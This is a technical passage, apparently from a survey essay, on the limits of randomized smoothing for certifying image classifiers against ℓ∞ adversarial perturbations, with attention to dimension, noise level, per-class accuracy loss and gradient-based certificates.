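Yang and colleagues prove a narrower theorem than their summary suggests, which describes a barrier for every smoothing technique that uses only the probability of the correct label. Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, the condition $s/a\le1/162$ limits $s$ to 0.0062. The published proof therefore bounds the radius that a scheme guarantees only when $p_A$ is about 0.506 or less, and not at $p_A=0.99$, where practical certificates are most useful.

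Some restriction on $s/a$ is unavoidable. For example, a scheme could replace the input by pure noise with probability 0.6 and otherwise leave it unchanged. If $p_A$ is at least 0.9, the noise alone contributes at least 0.5 to it. That contribution is the same for every input, so $A$ keeps at least half the vote however far the attacker moves. The scheme meets both conditions with $s=a=0.4$ and an infinite radius, but it is useless because every input it certifies has the same label.

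A scheme can certify two inputs under different labels only if $a \ge 2s$, or equivalently $s/a \le 1/2$. The theorem's proof covers $s/a$ only up to $1/162$, so it leaves out most of the range in which useful certificates are possible. The limits from Kumar's group and Wu's group apply to confident predictions, but the first holds only for independent noise and the second only for spherical noise. For more general noise and a high $p_A$, the available evidence consists of experiments and the bound from Blum's group, which is weak in this case.

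The constant $K$ also matters for images of realistic size. Yang and colleagues do not calculate it, but one step of the proof contributes a factor of about 17 and another a factor of about 100. If $K$ were their product, the bound for ImageNet at $s/a=1/162$ would be 1.2, more than the whole range from black to white. The theorem establishes how the radius shrinks as $d$ grows, but it does not rule out certifying a budget such as 8/255 at a particular image size.

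### More labels and more information

The theorem covers two-label classifiers, and Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether an equally strong barrier applies to classifiers with more labels. They add that existing certificates consider only the two most likely labels and bound how much each one's probability can change separately, so the theorem applies to those certificates too.

Treating several labels separately gives a modest gain in practice. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that estimating $p_B$ as well as $p_A$, instead of $p_A$ alone, raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. The gain would have to grow with the dimension $d$ to escape the bound, but for Gaussian noise the formula with $p_A$ and $p_B$ does not contain $d$.

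Learning more about the base classifier is a more promising way to escape the bound. The robustness condition protects against every region $U$ with the observed probability, and extra information could exclude many of these regions. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier "full-information" algorithm that uses many more statistics of the classifier's outputs, but it is about 100 times slower than methods that use only $p_A$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses a limit on how quickly the network's output can change.

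In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) respond to the impossibility results mainly by arguing that the limits are "a byproduct of current certification methods" and not a property of smoothed classifiers. This is compatible with the theorem, which limits what a user can guarantee from $p_A$ and does not measure the true robustness of any particular network. The distinction still matters for current practice. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard bounds as depending only on the label's probability and the size of the perturbation.

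### Pairs that differ in a single number

The accuracy condition is mild in that any classifier may do the distinguishing, but it applies to every pair of inputs at distance 1, including two photographs that differ in only one colour value of one pixel. The factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from these pairs, since each of the $d$ standard unit vectors changes one number. The condition also covers points that are not images, because the theorem assumes that the scheme is useful on all of $\mathbb R^d$.

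A practical classifier does not need to detect a change to one number. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma=5$, for example, the noisy copies of two images that differ by 1 in a single number have a total variation distance of 0.08. If the images differ by 1 in a thousand numbers, about as many as in an 18×18-pixel color patch, the distance is 0.998. The noise nearly erases the one-number difference, but a classifier that knows which two images to compare can still detect the thousand-number difference almost perfectly.

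## Why not simply add more noise?

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ∞ radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)/\sqrt d$. This radius shrinks as $d$ grows if $\sigma$ is fixed, but it would stay constant if $\sigma$ could grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$ without lowering $p_A$. The theorems do not rule that out for practical classifiers. Yang and colleagues derive their limit on the noise by requiring that inputs which differ in a single coordinate stay distinguishable, but an image classifier does not need to distinguish such inputs. In practice, the limit depends on how much noise can be added to real images before $p_A$ falls too far.

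### Larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues give a reason for optimism by showing a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 and at 224 pixels a side, both with noise of $\sigma=0.5$. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version and hard in the small one, because neighbouring pixels in a large image mostly repeat each other, so the eye averages the noise away.

A classifier can do the same. Suppose a classifier works on small images, and someone enlarges every image $k$ times per side, so that each pixel becomes a block of $k\times k$ identical pixels. A new classifier averages each block and passes the resulting small image to the old classifier. The average of $k^2$ independent noise values has a standard deviation $k$ times smaller than a single value. Noise of $k\sigma$ on the large image therefore becomes noise of $\sigma$ on the small one, and $p_A$ is exactly the same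 as before. The certified ℓ2 radius is $k$ times larger, which Cohen and colleagues prove for $k=2$. The number of inputs has grown by a factor of $k^2$, so the ℓ∞ radius is

$$\frac{k\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt{k^2d}}=\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt d}.$$

For example, enlarging a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of seven on each side gives 224 by 224 pixels, the usual ImageNet size. Noise of 0.25 becomes 1.75, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes 3.5, but the ℓ∞ radius is 2.3/255 in both cases. The adversarially trained network that certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 would still certify 25% of the enlarged ones, even though the required ℓ2 radius is now 12.2. Blum's group found the same pattern in their experiment with smaller enlargements of CIFAR-10 images.

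This does not contradict the theorems, because two images enlarged from different small ones differ in whole blocks, and those differences survive the noise as well as they did before.

The argument shows that extra resolution need not reduce the ℓ∞ radius, but not how to increase the radius. The averaging classifier certifies exactly the same radius as the classifier for the small image, and the user could equally well shrink the image before adding noise (a later section covers smoothing in fewer dimensions). A larger image can give a larger radius only if its fine detail raises $p_A$ even with $k$ times as much noise.

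Real photographs also differ from enlarged ones because their extra pixels carry information. A classifier that has to separate a thousand ImageNet classes, including many breeds of dog, may need detail that averaging removes. Averaging an ImageNet photograph over 7×7 blocks reduces noise of $\sigma=1$ to 0.14. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 83% accurate with noise of 0.12, but their ImageNet network was 44% accurate with $\sigma=1$. The comparison is rough because ImageNet is harder even without noise, but it suggests that many ImageNet classes depend on detail that the noise hides.

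### What more noise costs in accuracy

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each of three noise levels. The table gives each network's certified accuracy. The first row, at radius zero, is ordinary accuracy.

| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 0% | 37% | 33% |
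| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 2.5 | 1.6/255 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which caps the certified radius at about $3.8\sigma$. At every radius in the table where two noise levels can both certify images, the lower one certifies more, so extra noise on ImageNet helped only by raising that limit. On CIFAR-10, extra noise began to help slightly below the limit. At radius 0.75, which $\sigma=0.25$ can still certify, $\sigma=0.5$ certified 32% of images and $\sigma=0.25$ certified 25%.

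Certifying a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would need a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2. Ordinary accuracy fell by 10 points when $\sigma$ doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 and by 13 points when it doubled again. If the trend continued, ordinary accuracy would be around 20% at $\sigma=3.2$. Certified accuracy would be much lower, because at that noise level an image is certified at this radius only if the model labels nearly all of its 100,000 noisy copies correctly.

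Training cannot easily avoid this loss of accuracy. Cohen and colleagues fixed the noise at prediction time at $\sigma=0.5$, varied the noise used in training, and found that any mismatch lowered certified accuracy. Training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) studies the set of decision rules that a learner can obtain from noisy copies of its training data. In a small two-class example, some rule in this set fits all the training points when $\sigma=1/8$, but none does when $\sigma=1/2$. The accuracy of the best rule in the set tended to fall as the set became smaller.

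### Some classes lose far more than others

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, increased the noise much further on CIFAR-10, using the same $\sigma$ in training and prediction. In the table, the mean radius over all images counts a misclassified image as zero. Dividing it by the mean radius for correctly classified images gives the approximate overall accuracy in the second column.

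| σ | Accuracy | Worst class | Best class | Mean ℓ2 radius, all images | Mean ℓ2 radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 82% | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 47% | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 10% | 61% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 18% | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

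At $\sigma=3$, the average correctly classified image has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 8.3/255, just over the usual budget. But the classifier is right on only about 18% of images, compared with 10% for random guessing. Averaged over all images, the certified radius peaks at about 2.3/255, at a $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 1, because with more noise the drop in accuracy outweighs the increase in radius.

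The loss of accuracy is also uneven across classes. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles at $\sigma=0.12$, and on 22% of cats and 68% of ships at $\sigma=1$. A single figure for certified accuracy doesn't show these differences, and a class that matters to a user could have almost no certificates.

Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed networks trained without noise, to test whether voting under noise causes the imbalance by itself. On ImageNet, the median per-class accuracy fell from 78% without noise to 10% at $\sigma=0.25$. At $\sigma=0.5$, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy, while the best class still had 56%.

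### How noise shrinks a decision region

Mohapatra and colleagues explain the imbalance by the shape of each class's decision region, the set of inputs that receive its label. They call a region bounded if it fits inside a ball of finite radius. With $c$ classes, a label needs at least $1/c$ of the votes to win, so they define the smoothed region generously, as all the points where the label gets at least that share. The region has shrunk if smoothing makes the smallest ball that contains it smaller.

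They prove that every bounded region shrinks once

$$\sigma>\frac{r\sqrt c}{\sqrt{2(d-1)}},$$

and that a ball-shaped region disappears completely once

$$\sigma>\frac{r\sqrt c}{\sqrt d}.$$

A region inside the ball cannot collect more votes than the ball itself, so it disappears too.

The second result follows from the length of the noise. The class gets the most votes at the centre of the ball, and a noisy copy of the centre stays in the region only if the noise is shorter than $r$. The squared length of the noise averages $d\sigma^2$. Mohapatra and colleagues show that it falls below $1/c$ of this average with probability less than $1/c$. So if $r^2$ is smaller than $d\sigma^2/c$, the class gets too few votes to win even at the centre.

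In high dimension the region disappears even sooner, because nearly all noise vectors have a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. With two classes and $r=1$, Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that the region vanishes at $\sigma=0.651$ in 3 dimensions and at 0.141 in 50. The second number equals $1/\sqrt{50}$, the noise level at which the typical length reaches the radius of the ball. Having more classes makes little difference, because for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth raises the noise level at which the region vanishes by less than 2%. Once a class has lost its certificates in this way, slightly more noise therefore removes its correct predictions too.

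All images with values from 0 to 1 lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$ around a uniform mid-grey image. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that if a class's region lies inside that ball, no point in the region can be certified for $\sigma\ge0.708$, whatever the dimension. The length of the noise is nearly constant in high dimension, so the true threshold is close to 0.5.

Networks trained on noisy images exceed this apparent limit on the noise. Cohen and colleagues certified images at $\sigma=1$, and Mohapatra and colleagues did so at $\sigma=3$. The regions of those networks must therefore extend well beyond the ball that contains the images. This is plausible because, at $\sigma=1$, the distance from the noisy training images to the ball is at least about the ball's radius. The regions of the block-averaging classifier also extend beyond the ball, without limit in most directions, because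 it ignores any change that cancels out within a block. The theorem explains why networks trained on clean images fail so quickly under noise, but it does not limit how much noise a network can tolerate once it has learned to ignore it.

### Regions that narrow to a tip

Mohapatra and colleagues also study unbounded regions that lie on one side of some flat boundary. Suppose such a region fits inside a cone whose sides make an angle $\theta$ with its axis. They prove that heavy noise pushes the tip of the region back if

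$$\tan\theta<\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2c\log(c-1)}}.$$

For CIFAR-10 this covers any cone with $\theta$ below 83.2°, and for ImageNet any cone with $\theta$ below 75.2°. With two classes the right-hand side is infinite, so every cone narrower than a half-space qualifies. A half-space does not shrink, consistent with the earlier result that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged.

If a region is exactly a cone, adding noise moves its tip back in proportion to $\sigma$. The noise pushes an input sideways by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the label keeps its majority only where the cone is at least that wide, which starts at a depth of about $\sigma\sqrt d/\tan\theta$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.25$, this depth is about 14 when $\theta=45°$, far more than the ℓ2 distances that matter for certification. When $\theta=83°$, it is still about 1.7.

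For a point on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions, the largest certified radius was 84% of the distance to the cone's surface at $\theta=80°$ and 49% at $\theta=10°$. In both cases, the certified radius fell to zero as $\sigma$ kept increasing.

### Why training on noise does not restore the balance

Training on noisy images expands compact classes, because the noisy copies spread well beyond the classes' original regions. This offsets part of the shrinkage. At $\sigma=0.12$, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was 0% without noise training and 67% with it.

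But the two effects do not cancel exactly, and heavy noise in training can favour some classes. Mohapatra and colleagues prove this with a problem where each input is a single number. In one version, class 1 is always at 0, while class 2 is mostly at $-a$ but sometimes far on the other side, at $ka$. Suppose 90% of class 2 is at $-1$ and 10% is at 15. Without noise, a classifier can label every point correctly. Under very heavy noise, the learner can detect little more than the average of each class, which is 0 for class 1 and 0.6 for class 2. A point at $-1$ is closer to 0 than to 0.6, so the classifier assigns it to class 1 and gets 90% of class 2 wrong. When they scale the data to lie between 0 and 1, this kind of failure begins at a $\sigma$ of around 0.7.

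Mohapatra and colleagues also tested whether networks see too few noisy copies of each image during training. Standard training uses one copy at a time. With 10 copies, the accuracy of the worst CIFAR-10 class at $\sigma=1$ rose from 22% to 28%, but with 50 copies it fell to 3%. At $\sigma=0.5$, it rose from 46% to 51% and then fell to zero. The theory does not predict that collapse in any detail, and training difficulties may have contributed. They recommend limiting $\sigma$ and fitting the training noise to the geometry of the data.

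### Weak certificates and weak classifiers

If adding noise makes the smoothed classifier stop predicting a class, it misclassifies that class's images, and a better proof can't fix those errors. A small certified radius is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be robust at a larger radius than the proof can establish.

Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case of a loose certificate. The input is a single number, and the base classifier returns B between $-t$ and $t$ and A everywhere else. With $\sigma=1$ and $t=0.66$, A gets 51% of the votes at 0, which gives a certified radius of 0.025. But B's share of the votes is highest at 0, so moving the input in either direction only gives A more votes. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and its true radius is infinite.

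Real networks fall between this case and a linear classifier, whose certificate is exact. The ImageNet images that withstood Cohen and colleagues' attacks at twice the certified radius may be much more robust than their certificates guarantee. If so, the gap between certified and actual robustness is at least as large under ℓ∞, because a classifier that withstands every ℓ2 change up to $2R$ also withstands every ℓ∞ change up to $2R/\sqrt d$.

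Another example of a certificate that shrinks regardless of the classifier comes from Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*. He derives certificates for every whole-number ℓp norm, using noise whose density falls off as $\exp(-|z/\sigma|^p)$. The proof limits how much the label probabilities can change by using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For ℓ4, an attack of size $\epsilon$ cannot change the label if

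$$\frac{\epsilon^4}{\sigma^4}+2.03\,\sqrt d\,\frac{\epsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\le-\log\!\left(2\sqrt{p_Ap_B}+1-p_A-p_B\right).$$

With $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, this formula certifies a radius of $0.12\sigma$ on CIFAR-10 and $0.045\sigma$ on ImageNet. For a one-dimensional input, it would certify $0.78\sigma$. Hayes concludes that the certifiable radius vanishes as $p$ grows. But the formula depends only on the label probabilities, the noise scale and the dimension, so if those match, it gives a robust network and a fragile one the same radius. The smaller radius limits what the method can certify, but it does not show that attacks succeed at those distances.

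Closing the gap between certified and true radii is difficult in general. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method that inspects a network directly can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius. On small networks, however, complete methods can find the true answer. They have certified high robustness in networks trained against strong attacks, where most incomplete methods failed because their certificates were too weak.

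### Keeping noise and attacks within the valid range

At $\sigma=1$, more than 60% of the noisy pixel values fall outside [0, 1], the valid range for images. An obvious idea is to keep the noisy values within this range, which might let the classifier remain accurate with more noise.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines two ways to keep noisy inputs valid. The first is to clip each invalid value to 0 or 1. The certified radius is still $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, because the clipping is the same for every input and can count as the first step of the base classifier.

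The second is to discard noisy copies outside an allowed set and count votes only among the rest. Khilji and colleagues prove that the ordinary ℓ2 formula remains valid if the allowed set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of images with values from 0 to 1 is convex. Almost no complete noisy image would fall inside this set, so the user can redraw each invalid value separately.

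The same theorem implies that discarding invalid copies makes no pair of inputs easier to tell apart than it is under ordinary Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$. Valid images may be easier for a network to handle, but they provide no additional information. Converting the radius to ℓ∞ still requires dividing it by $\sqrt d$.

If the allowed set is not convex, the ordinary formula can give false certificates. Suppose a system discards 90% of the noisy copies, and 90% of the rest receive label A. The vote share for A is 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy is both kept and labelled A is 0.09. The Gaussian proof applies to this probability. The vote share can change much faster, because the fraction of discarded copies also changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues prove that if the filter can be arbitrary, vote shares among the kept copies do not guarantee any positive radius.

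One published system keeps only the noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image on which the network is more than 90% confident. In a test at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the ordinary formula appeared to certify 60% of images. A valid calculation, which also counts the discarded copies, certified 32%, and smoothing without any filter certified 39%. A search of 128 images chosen in advance found 12 where a change within the supposedly safe radius altered the label. A second experiment used a filter designed to permit a stronger proof, but smoothing without the filter again certified more images.

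Restricting the attacker to valid images does not remove the factor of $\sqrt d$ either. For any budget $\epsilon$ up to 0.5, every pixel value between 0 and 1 can either rise or fall by $\epsilon$ and stay in range. At least one corner of the ℓ∞ cube is therefore a valid image, and the most fragile classifier can still have its boundary facing that corner.

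## Do gradients or other facts about the classifier enlarge the certificate?

A certificate based on class probabilities must hold for every base classifier consistent with them. Each additional fact about the real classifier rules out some of these candidates. If it rules out the most fragile ones, the certified radius grows without any change to the network or the noise.

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra and colleagues write this as two nested problems. The inner problem fixes an attack $\delta$ and finds the lowest probability of $A$ after the attack, among all smoothed classifiers $h$ that match the known facts. If the user knows the class probability and its gradient, this is

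$$\min_h\ h_A(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_A(x)=p_A,\quad \nabla h_A(x)=\nabla p_A(x).$$

The outer problem is to find every $\delta$ for which this minimum stays above one half. Without the gradient condition, these $\delta$ form the usual ℓ2 ball. Adding a condition can only raise the minimum, so it can only enlarge the certified region.

Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian-smoothed classifier equals its Taylor series everywhere. Someone who knew $p_A$ and all its derivatives at $x$ exactly could therefore reconstruct $p_A$ at every other point and find the whole region where $A$ keeps its majority. They conclude that the impossibility theorems cannot extend to certificates that use higher-order information. This holds for exact derivatives, but a user has only estimates from sampling, and even the first derivative takes many samples to estimate.

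### The most fragile classifier with a known gradient

When the opponent has to match only $p_A$, it labels a point $A$ wherever the density ratio is below a constant. When it also has to match the gradient, a linear function of the point's position replaces the constant. For an attack directly against the gradient, only the position along the attack direction matters. The density ratio grows exponentially in that direction, and an exponential curve crosses a straight line at most twice, so the region labelled $A$ is a slab between two parallel flat boundaries.

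Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, independently derived the same ℓ2 certificate. Suppose the slab extends a distance $u\sigma$ ahead of the input, in the direction of the attack, and $v\sigma$ behind it. The observed values determine $u$ and $v$:

$$\Phi(u)+\Phi(v)-1=p_A,\qquad \varphi(u)-\varphi(v)=\sigma\,\|\nabla p_A(x)\|_2,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The certified radius $R$ is the distance at which the slab holds only half of the noisy copies:

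$$\Phi\!\left(u-\frac R\sigma\right)+\Phi\!\left(v+\frac R\sigma\right)-1=\frac12.$$

The gradient is largest when the rear boundary is infinitely far away, in which case the slab is the ordinary half-space and the radius does not improve. If the gradient is smaller, the opponent must place some of its errors behind the input, where they do not help the attack. The table gives the certified ℓ2 radius, calculated from these equations, for three gradient sizes.

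| $p_A$ | Largest possible gradient (same as $p_A$ alone) | Half the largest | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.01σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.43σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 3.17σ | 3.29σ |

Knowing that the gradient is zero nearly triples the certified radius at $p_A=0.6$, but adds only 11% at $p_A=0.99$. The gain is limited because the opponent can make the gradient zero by placing errors on just two opposite sides of the input, rather than evenly all around it. Levine and colleagues compare this arrangement to a sandwich. Each side then has half the errors, so at high $p_A$ the radius is about what $p_A$ alone would justify if the error rate were halved.

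Some classifier attains the bound, so no proof using only $p_A$ and the gradient can certify a larger ℓ2 radius. Levine and colleagues describe this as a fundamental negative result. The equations do not contain $d$, so converting these radii to ℓ∞ still means dividing by $\sqrt d$.

### Why the gradient helps more against ℓ1 than ℓ∞

Using the gradient's direction can give a larger ℓ∞ certificate than this conversion does. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the certified region is convex, so checking the corners of the set of allowed attacks is enough. They also prove that the certified distance is smallest directly against the gradient and does not decrease as the attack turns away from that direction.

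Knowing the gradient can enlarge the ℓ1 certificate a lot if the gradient is spread over thousands of coordinates. Each corner of the ℓ1 ball changes only one coordinate, so it is nearly perpendicular to such a gradient. An ℓ∞ attacker, however, can pick the corner of the cube whose signs all oppose the gradient. If the gradient's components resemble independent draws from a Gaussian, this corner is only 37° from the worst direction, directly opposite the gradient, so the ℓ∞ radius gains little more than the ℓ2 radius.

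A gradient concentrated on a few input coordinates does enlarge the ℓ∞ certificate. In the extreme case, the classifier uses only one pixel value, and $p_A$ alone certified a radius of 0.009 when the true ℓ∞ margin was 0.5. This classifier's gradient has the largest possible size, so only one smoothed classifier fits both the gradient and $p_A$, and knowing both exactly would certify the full 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the same holds for every two-class linear classifier, whose certified region grows from a ball to the entire correct half-space.

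A slightly smaller gradient removes almost all of this gain. Suppose that $p_A=0.99$ and that the gradient still involves only one pixel value. The opponent can start with the one-pixel classifier and add two error regions, far from the input and on opposite sides of it, along a direction that changes all the other values equally. The two regions cancel each other's effect on the gradient. An attacker who leaves the decisive value alone can then move the input into one of them. This construction limits the ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify:

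| Gradient, as a share of the largest possible | Limit on the ℓ∞ radius | Gain over $p_A$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | $2.8\sigma/\sqrt d$ | 20% |
| 89% | $3.2\sigma/\sqrt d$ | 39% |
| 99% | $3.9\sigma/\sqrt d$ | 67% |

For any other gradient of the same size, some corner of the cube lies in a worse direction, so the limits still apply. The factor of $\sqrt d$ also remains at any fixed share below 100%. By the same construction, an ℓ1 certificate with a widely spread gradient could gain up to 39% at a share of 89%, while the ℓ2 radius would gain less than 1%.

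Trained networks are unlikely to have gradients close enough to the maximum for the ℓ∞ radius to exceed the high-dimensional limit. A gradient near the maximum means that almost all the errors under noise lie beyond one flat boundary. If the errors came equally from ten perpendicular directions, the gradient at $p_A=0.99$ would be only about 40% of the maximum. An image classifier that uses many features probably makes errors in many directions.

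### The cost of estimating a gradient

The estimated gradient is an average of noise vectors, so it has a substantial length by chance even when the true gradient is zero. The number of queries needed to make this error small grows in proportion to $d$. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 billion queries for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image.

The gradient's Euclidean length is enough for an ℓ2 certificate. An ℓ1 certificate also needs the gradient's largest component, which is easy to estimate, and an ℓ∞ certificate needs the sum of the absolute values of all its components.

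Levine and colleagues estimate the squared length of the gradient by grouping the queries into pairs. If both queries in a pair returned $A$, they take the dot product of the two noise vectors; otherwise the pair counts as zero. The expected value is $\sigma^4\|\nabla p_A\|_2^2$. This avoids estimating every component, but the number of queries needed still grows in proportion to $d$. According to their error bound, ruling out the largest possible gradient for a CIFAR-10 image at $p_A=0.8$ takes over 100 million queries, even if the true gradient is zero.

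Mohapatra and colleagues use the queries more efficiently. They split the queries into two halves, average the noise vectors in each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. This compares every query in one half with every query in the other, so the number of queries needed grows only as $\sqrt d$. With 200,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and $p_A=0.8$, if the gradient is zero, their bound can show that it is below about 15% of the largest possible.

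The sum that the ℓ∞ certificate needs has no such shortcut. Its estimator still requires a number of queries proportional to $d$. Mohapatra and colleagues call this impractical, so for most purposes they still compute the ℓ∞ radius by dividing the ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt d$.

### Measured gains

Mohapatra and colleagues tested their certificates on the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained. For both their certificates and the ordinary one, they used 200,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. Certified accuracy rose significantly under ℓ1 and only marginally under ℓ2. It also rose significantly for ℓ2 attacks that change only the red channel, because these attacks usually cannot point directly against the gradient.

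For ℓ∞, they raised the number of queries on CIFAR-10 to four million per image and still found only small gains. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, this takes about ten minutes per image. The same precision on ImageNet would need about 200 million queries per image. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that a better estimator could increase the ℓ∞ gains, but the limits in the table above apply even when the gradient is known exactly.

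They also say that their result exceeds the best ℓ∞ radius that existing methods could certify, because Gaussian noise was known to be optimal. This overstates the theorems, which establish only how the radius depends on $d$.

Gradient information improves the ℓ1 certificates from Gaussian noise, but uniform noise still certifies more under ℓ1 without it. The advantage of Gaussian noise is that one smoothed classifier gets good certificates against both ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, while uniform noise does poorly under ℓ2. On ImageNet, most of the improvement from the gradient came at small radii, where $p_A$ tends to be low. This agrees with the table of ℓ2 radii, where the gradient matters most when $p_A$ is near one half.

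Levine and colleagues found that their estimator needed too many samples to be practical, even on tiny images. When they shrank MNIST digits to 7×7 pixels (49 numbers), the certified radius did not increase significantly until they used 10 million queries per image. When they reduced the images further to 10 numbers, one million queries gave a marginal increase.

With few queries, using the gradient can make the certificate smaller. The user has to divide the allowed failure probability between the estimates of $p_A$ and the gradient, which lowers the bound on $p_A$. If the gradient estimate is too imprecise to help, the radius falls slightly.

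### Querying in opposite pairs

Levine and colleagues therefore propose Gaussian dipole smoothing, which uses fewer queries to test whether the errors lie in different directions. Whenever they query the network at $x+\varepsilon$, they also query it at $x-\varepsilon$. If the network misclassifies both points, a single attack cannot move the input towards both of them.

Let $S$ be the probability that both queries return $A$, and $D$ the probability that the query at $x+\varepsilon$ returns $A$ while its opposite does not. These add up to $p_A$. The certified radius $R=r\sigma$ then solves

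$$\Phi\!\big(\Phi^{-1}(D)-r\big)+\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+S}{2}\right)-r\right)-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1-S}{2}\right)-r\right)=\frac12.$$

For example, at $p_A=0.8$, the radius is the usual $0.84\sigma$ if two opposite points are never both errors, as with a half-space. If errors at opposite points are independent, the radius rises to $0.90\sigma$. If every error has an error opposite it, the radius reaches $1.27\sigma$, the same as for a zero gradient. At $p_A=0.99$, independent errors increase the radius by less than 0.1%.

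The user estimates only two probabilities, so the number of queries does not depend on $d$, but only half as many queries are independent of each other. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method gave modest gains, most clearly with a million queries per image. Images with small certificates benefited most. For images on which all 100,000 queries returned $A$, the radius at $\sigma=0.25$ fell from 0.953 to 0.947.

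Dipole smoothing also certifies an ℓ2 ball, as using the gradient's length does. It therefore increases the ℓ∞ radius by the same percentage as the ℓ2 radius and does not remove the factor of $\sqrt d$.

### A limit on everything the same queries can show

If the certificate has to hold for every base classifier, a finite sample of noisy copies and their labels limits the radius, whether the user estimates second derivatives or any other statistic from it.

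Suppose we take any base classifier and change its label to $B$ at every point more than $4.35\sigma$ from the input in the direction of one corner of the ℓ∞ cube. Only about one noisy copy in 147,000 falls in the altered region, so about half the time, 100,000 queries all miss it and return the same answers as the original classifier. But an attack slightly longer than $4.35\sigma$ towards that corner moves most of the noisy copies into the altered region, which changes the smoothed label to $B$.

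A valid method therefore cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius larger than $4.35\sigma/\sqrt d$ much more than half the time, even if it uses gradients, higher derivatives or opposite pairs. For a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, $\sigma$ would still have to be at least 2.8.

The limit also applies to the one-pixel classifier. With $\sigma=0.25$ and an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, 100,000 queries can reliably certify an ℓ∞ radius of at most about 0.02, although a user who knew the exact gradient could certify 0.5. Certifying 0.5 with queries would take more than $10^{2600}$ of them, because the user would have to rule out extremely rare errors near the far corners.

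Mohapatra and colleagues are right that exact derivatives would overcome the impossibility theorems, but no realistic number of queries can estimate them precisely enough. To exceed the sampling limit, a user must either assume something about the base classifier or query it under different noise.

### Full-information certificates

Another way to learn more from each query is to record the classifier's scores instead of only its label. Two networks might both return $A$ on 90% of noisy copies, and label counts would not show that $A$ scores barely above the other labels in one network and far above them in the other.

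*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020), by Dvijotham and colleagues, extends smoothing to arbitrary noise distributions and needs only black-box access to the model. It uses f-divergences to bound how far an attack can shift the distribution of noisy inputs. Yang and colleagues describe its "full-information" algorithm as about 100 times slower, which would mean about 25 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image instead of 15 seconds.

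For Gaussian noise, an f-divergence between the distributions before and after an attack $\delta$ depends only on $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. A certificate that constrains the attack only through an f-divergence therefore treats all directions alike, however much information it uses about the scores at the original input. Such a certificate can enlarge the ℓ2 ball, but the ℓ∞ radius still shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for a given ℓ2 radius. The sampling limit also applies, because queries that return scores can miss the altered region just as queries that return labels can.

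### Assuming a limit on how fast the outputs change

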